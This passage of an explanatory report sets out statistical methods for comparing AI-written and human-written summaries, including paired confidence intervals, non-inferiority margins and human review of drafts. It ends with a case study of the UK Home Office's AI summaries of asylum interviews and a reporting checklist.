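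Both sides summarized the same reports, so the council can narrow the interval by analyzing the difference on each report. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for two AI models, but it works equally well for an AI and people:

SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2*r* × SE₁ × SE₂)

SE₁ and SE₂ are the two standard errors, and *r* is the correlation between the two sides' scores on the same report. The scores can be correlated because some reports are hard for everyone. If *r* is 0.3, the standard error of the difference falls to 49 points and the interval runs from −61 to 131, so the council still cannot tell who did better.

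A weighted total is also hard to picture. Readers will probably find it easier to understand the share of summaries with at least one major or critical error. Suppose the 100 reports divide like this:

| | Clerk's summary seriously faulty | Clerk's summary not seriously faulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's summary seriously faulty | 8 | 12 |
| AI's summary not seriously faulty | 19 | 61 |

The AI's rate is 20% and the clerks' is 27%, so the AI's is 7 percentage points lower. The standard error of this paired difference is √(12 + 19 − 7²/100) ÷ 100, or 5.5 percentage points, which gives an interval from 18 points lower to 4 points higher.

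Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it treats ten summaries by one clerk as if ten people had written them. Miller shows that on one reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled once the calculation allowed for such grouping. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

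The council should also report **how much the clerks differ**. Suppose ten clerks made 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 10 serious errors. Their average is 3.1, compared with 2.2 for the AI on the same number of reports. But half of the clerks did better than the AI's average, and without the last clerk the human average would be 2.3. Almost all of the AI's advantage is due to one clerk, whom the council could train or move to other work. Someone who saw only the averages might also replace the other nine clerks, who on average do about as well as the tool.

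**Results by kind of error** can also change the decision. If omissions account for 120 of the AI's 202 errors but only 40 of the clerks' 151, the AI made fewer additions and distortions than the clerks (82 against 111). The council might fix much of the problem by giving the AI a list of points that every summary must cover, but it would then have to test the new instructions on other reports.

### How much worse is acceptable

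If the tool saves money, it may be enough for the council that the AI is not much worse than the human baseline. Medical researchers test this with a non-inferiority margin, which *Non-Inferiority and Equivalence Tests in A Sequential Multiple-Assignment Randomized Trial (SMART)* (2017) defines as how much loss an investigator will accept in return for other benefits, such as lower cost. A margin of zero turns the test into an ordinary test of whether the new treatment is better.

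The new treatment passes if the whole confidence interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) cites CAP-IT, a trial of antibiotics for children with pneumonia, as an example. The researchers would accept a lower dose if the upper end of the 90% interval for the difference was below 8 percentage points. The difference was 0.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to 3.9, so the lower dose passed.

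In the council's study, the 95% interval shows that the AI's rate of seriously faulty summaries could be up to 3.8 points higher than the clerks'. The AI passes with a margin of 5 points and fails with a margin of 2. With a margin of 3, it fails on the 95% interval but passes on a 90% interval, whose upper end is 2.1. The council therefore has to fix both the margin and the confidence level before it sees the results, so that it can't choose whichever combination gives the answer it wants.

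A margin fixed in advance can still be too lenient. *What to make of non-inferiority and equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) quotes a warning by Flacco and colleagues that a finding of non-inferiority is "almost certain" if the margin is lenient enough. The council can check its margin by converting it into a number of summaries. If it publishes 5,000 a year, a margin of 5 percentage points means accepting up to 250 more each year that seriously mislead someone. If councilors would not defend that number in public, they should choose a smaller margin.

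The margin should depend on how people will use the text. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared people and language models at deciding whether "they" refers to one person or several, or is used generically. It set the margin at 2 points because a smaller difference would hardly affect the linguistic analysis that relies on the labels. A 2-point margin might be far too wide for critical errors in a summary of medical advice.

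A smaller margin requires a larger sample. If both sides' true rates are 10%, a study without pairing needs about 565 summaries per side for an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 5 points, and about 3,500 with a margin of 2. A study that is too small will usually fail the test even if the AI is just as good as people. For example, *Stateful CARS* (2026), a study of AI agents, found an average difference of zero across 15 tasks, but the interval reached the margin, so the researchers could not certify non-inferiority. They rightly add that this is not evidence of harm.

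Critical errors need their own margin. Finding a critical error in 2 of 100 AI summaries is compatible with a true rate as high as 7%, so the council's study cannot support any useful claim about critical errors. The council should say so and not use the result for all serious errors as a substitute.

### Is matching people good enough?

*A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting* (2024) argues for parity as a standard. It proposes an audit in which language models and human experts classify the same medical reports. The aim is to show that the models perform on a par with the experts, within a set margin, and explicitly not that they are better. A model that meets this standard would be useful because it can process far more reports than the experts have time for.

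Demanding more than parity can also do harm. Suppose the council's error rates, 20% with the AI and 27% without it, are the true ones. Each year that the council waits for an error-free tool, residents get 350 more seriously faulty summaries than the AI would have produced. People who reject the tool because of its 20% error rate may not realize that they are keeping a process with a higher one.

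Equal error rates do not always mean equal risk, partly because an AI system can repeat the same error everywhere. Ten clerks will misread different things, but a tool that takes "outline permission" to mean final approval may do so in every report that uses the term, and in every council that uses the tool, so residents cannot discover the mistake by comparing summaries. The errors may also all fall on one group of people. Repeated errors are easier to fix, since one change to the instructions may remove them everywhere, while clerks have to learn one by one. But somebody has to notice the pattern first, so evaluators should group the AI's errors by cause and by type of source.

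**Readers may also check AI summaries less carefully.** In The Star's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system* (2025), Martha Dark, founder of the campaign group Foxglove, argued that even if a person makes the final decision on an asylum claim, there is still a risk if that person relies on an inaccurate summary. An inaccurate summary by a colleague poses the same risk, so her argument counts against parity only if people trust AI more than colleagues. The hospital trial in which doctors overlooked errors in AI drafts does not settle this, because the doctors were not also given colleagues' drafts with the same errors. An evaluator could test it by showing readers identical summaries labeled as a clerk's or an AI's and recording how often they open the source.

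Finally, **there may be nobody to answer for an error**. A resident can ask a clerk to explain a summary, and the clerk's manager can act if it is wrong. But people's errors often go uncorrected too, as Maier found with American newspapers. The council could also make an employee responsible for the AI's summaries and give that person enough time to investigate complaints.

Parity therefore seems a reasonable standard when readers can easily open the source and an error would do them little harm. It is too low when a summary affects someone who never sees it. In those cases, the AI should be clearly better than people, or the organization should add safeguards that human-written summaries do not need.

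One such safeguard is to have people review the AI's drafts, and the council should test this as a third arm of the study. Suppose clerks review the 100 AI summaries and remove 108 minor errors, ten major errors and one critical error, but introduce ten minor errors and two major ones. That leaves 82 minor errors, 12 major and one critical. The reviewed drafts then have no more errors than the clerks' own summaries at any severity level, so no choice of weights would make them score worse.

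Such a result is not guaranteed, though, because the post-edited WMT translations had no fewer major errors than those written from scratch. Reviewers may also become less careful after hundreds of good drafts, so the council should run the test during normal work and record how long each review takes. It should also test whether a colleague's review would improve the clerks' own summaries just as much.

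### AI summaries of asylum interviews

Officials who decide asylum claims in the UK work from interview transcripts that can be more than 50 pages long. Since April 2026, all of these officials have had access to a tool that summarizes the transcripts. The tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 by the British digital rights organization Open Rights Group.

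The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot that ran between May and October 2024. Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it, and removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information. Caseworkers who got the remaining summaries reviewed transcripts an average of 23 minutes (32%) faster than a comparison group without the tool. Quality reviewers approved a similar share of decisions in both groups.

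The pilot had 15 people working without AI in each of its two phases, but only to compare times and decisions. Nobody asked them to summarize a transcript, so there is no human rate to compare with the 9%.

The result on decisions is also narrower than it seems. Specialists had already removed the faulty summaries, so the pilot tested whether *good* summaries harm decisions. Caseworkers now use the tool without that filter. Open Rights Group reports that specialists checked an estimated 0.3% of the summaries from April to July 2026. The estimate is based on about 70,000 cases because the Home Office has not published the number of summaries.

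Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that specialists checked 203 summaries after the rollout. Of these, 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed, which leaves 19 without either verdict. A second review covered 56 summaries that had failed or raised a concern, and 30 of them failed, or 15% of the original 203. If the 203 were a random sample, the true failure rate could be from 17% to 28% by the first review and from 11% to 20% by the second.

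EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes the group's conclusion that both rates are "significantly higher" than the pilot's 9%. The figures count different things, though the tool may well have done worse in live use. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries with missing information. Under the later rule, which Illingworth quotes, a summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or scores 2 or below for consistency. Specialists also score whether it includes the most important facts, but a low score on this does not make it fail. The later rate could therefore leave out summaries with serious omissions and include summaries that are accurate but not useful.

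Comparing the AI's 22% failure rate with an existing figure for human work may be misleading. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) found that only 54% of the asylum decisions sampled in the year to October 2025 got a satisfactory quality score, though the Home Office's own analysis gave 62%. The inspection's figure implies a 46% failure rate for people, about twice the AI's, but this does not establish that the AI is twice as good.

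That would be a very poor borrowed baseline. A caseworker making a decision has to judge evidence and apply the law, while the tool only has to summarize a transcript. The reviewers also used different rules. Caseworkers may also have used AI in making the decisions. In the inspectors' survey, 38 of 252 decision makers said they had used AI tools other than the two official ones for decisions or interviews, and inspectors found that some staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately.

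According to the inspection, the Home Office already grades errors in decisions as minor, significant or critical, depending on whether they affect the outcome. To build a matched baseline, specialists could adapt these grades to summaries. They could have caseworkers summarize 100 transcripts for a colleague who has to decide the claim, then grade those summaries and the AI's without knowing which are which.

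If specialists failed 5% of the caseworkers' summaries and 22% of the AI's, the Home Office would find it hard to defend the tool's accuracy. If they failed 40% of the caseworkers' summaries and 22% of the AI's, Open Rights Group would need a reason other than the error rate to demand that the tool be suspended. The comparison would still be imperfect, because a caseworker without the tool presumably relies on notes and memory of the transcript, not on a finished summary. The evaluator should therefore also test what caseworkers know about a case after reading with and without the tool.

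A human baseline would not show whether caseworkers still read the transcript properly. Alex Norris, then the minister responsible, stressed in a written answer to Parliament (Norris (2026), in *Asylum*) that decision makers cannot use the tool to decide a claim. Illingworth replies that the 23 minutes saved are minutes of reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. That does not quite follow, because a caseworker who already knows the outline of a case might read faster without missing anything. The published figures imply that reading time fell from about 72 minutes to 49, but caseworkers might also be skipping pages. The Home Office could find out by giving caseworkers training cases in which the summary leaves out a decisive fact and counting how many find it in the transcript.

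It would not settle the **claimant's rights** either. Claimants are not told that AI summarized their interview, and Illingworth points out that they can correct the interview record but cannot see the summary. According to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims*, three barristers concluded that parts of this practice are probably unlawful, particularly where applicants do not know about the tools. Their objection would apply even if the AI made fewer errors than any caseworker.

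The Home Office may publish more evidence about the pilots. In June 2026, Britain's information regulator let it withhold further material that had been requested about them (ICO, 2026). In October, the department told WIRED that it had committed to publishing updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). Those evaluations will be much more informative if they include summaries written by people.

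### A one-page reporting checklist

Existing checklists for AI research cover only part of what a reader needs to judge such a comparison. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) lists 22 concerns about evaluations and finds that two major conferences' checklists have no specific item for 14 of them. The list below is for comparisons of human and AI summaries.

| Item | What to report |
| --- | --- |
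| Purpose | The decision that depends on the result, the intended reader, and the standard: no errors, ordinary practice, expert work or the reader's own understanding |
| Sources | How many, how chosen, and any that the evaluator excluded |
| AI | Model version, date, settings, full instructions, and attempts per summary |
| People | Number, job, recruitment, time, pay, tools, and precautions against undisclosed AI use |
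| Task | Length limit, rule on outside knowledge, and any difference between what people and the AI received |
| Error rules | Definitions of additions, distortions and omissions; treatment of inferences, ambiguity and repeated errors; unit of count |
| Checkers | Who they were, whether they could guess the writer, and their catch and false-alarm rates for each side |
| Counts | Errors by kind and severity for each side, and the share of summaries with a major or critical error |
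| Single score, if any | The weights, the reason for them, and the weights at which the winner changes |
| Difference | Paired difference with its confidence interval, allowing for several summaries by the same person |
| Spread | Results for each human writer, without names |
| Margin | Its size, the reason for it, the confidence level, and proof that the evaluator fixed them in advance |
| Patterns | Errors that the AI repeats, and types of source or groups of people that they affect most |
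| Reviewed drafts | Errors that reviewers removed, missed and introduced, and time per review |
| Use | How many live summaries somebody will check, who answers for errors, and how the people affected can correct them |
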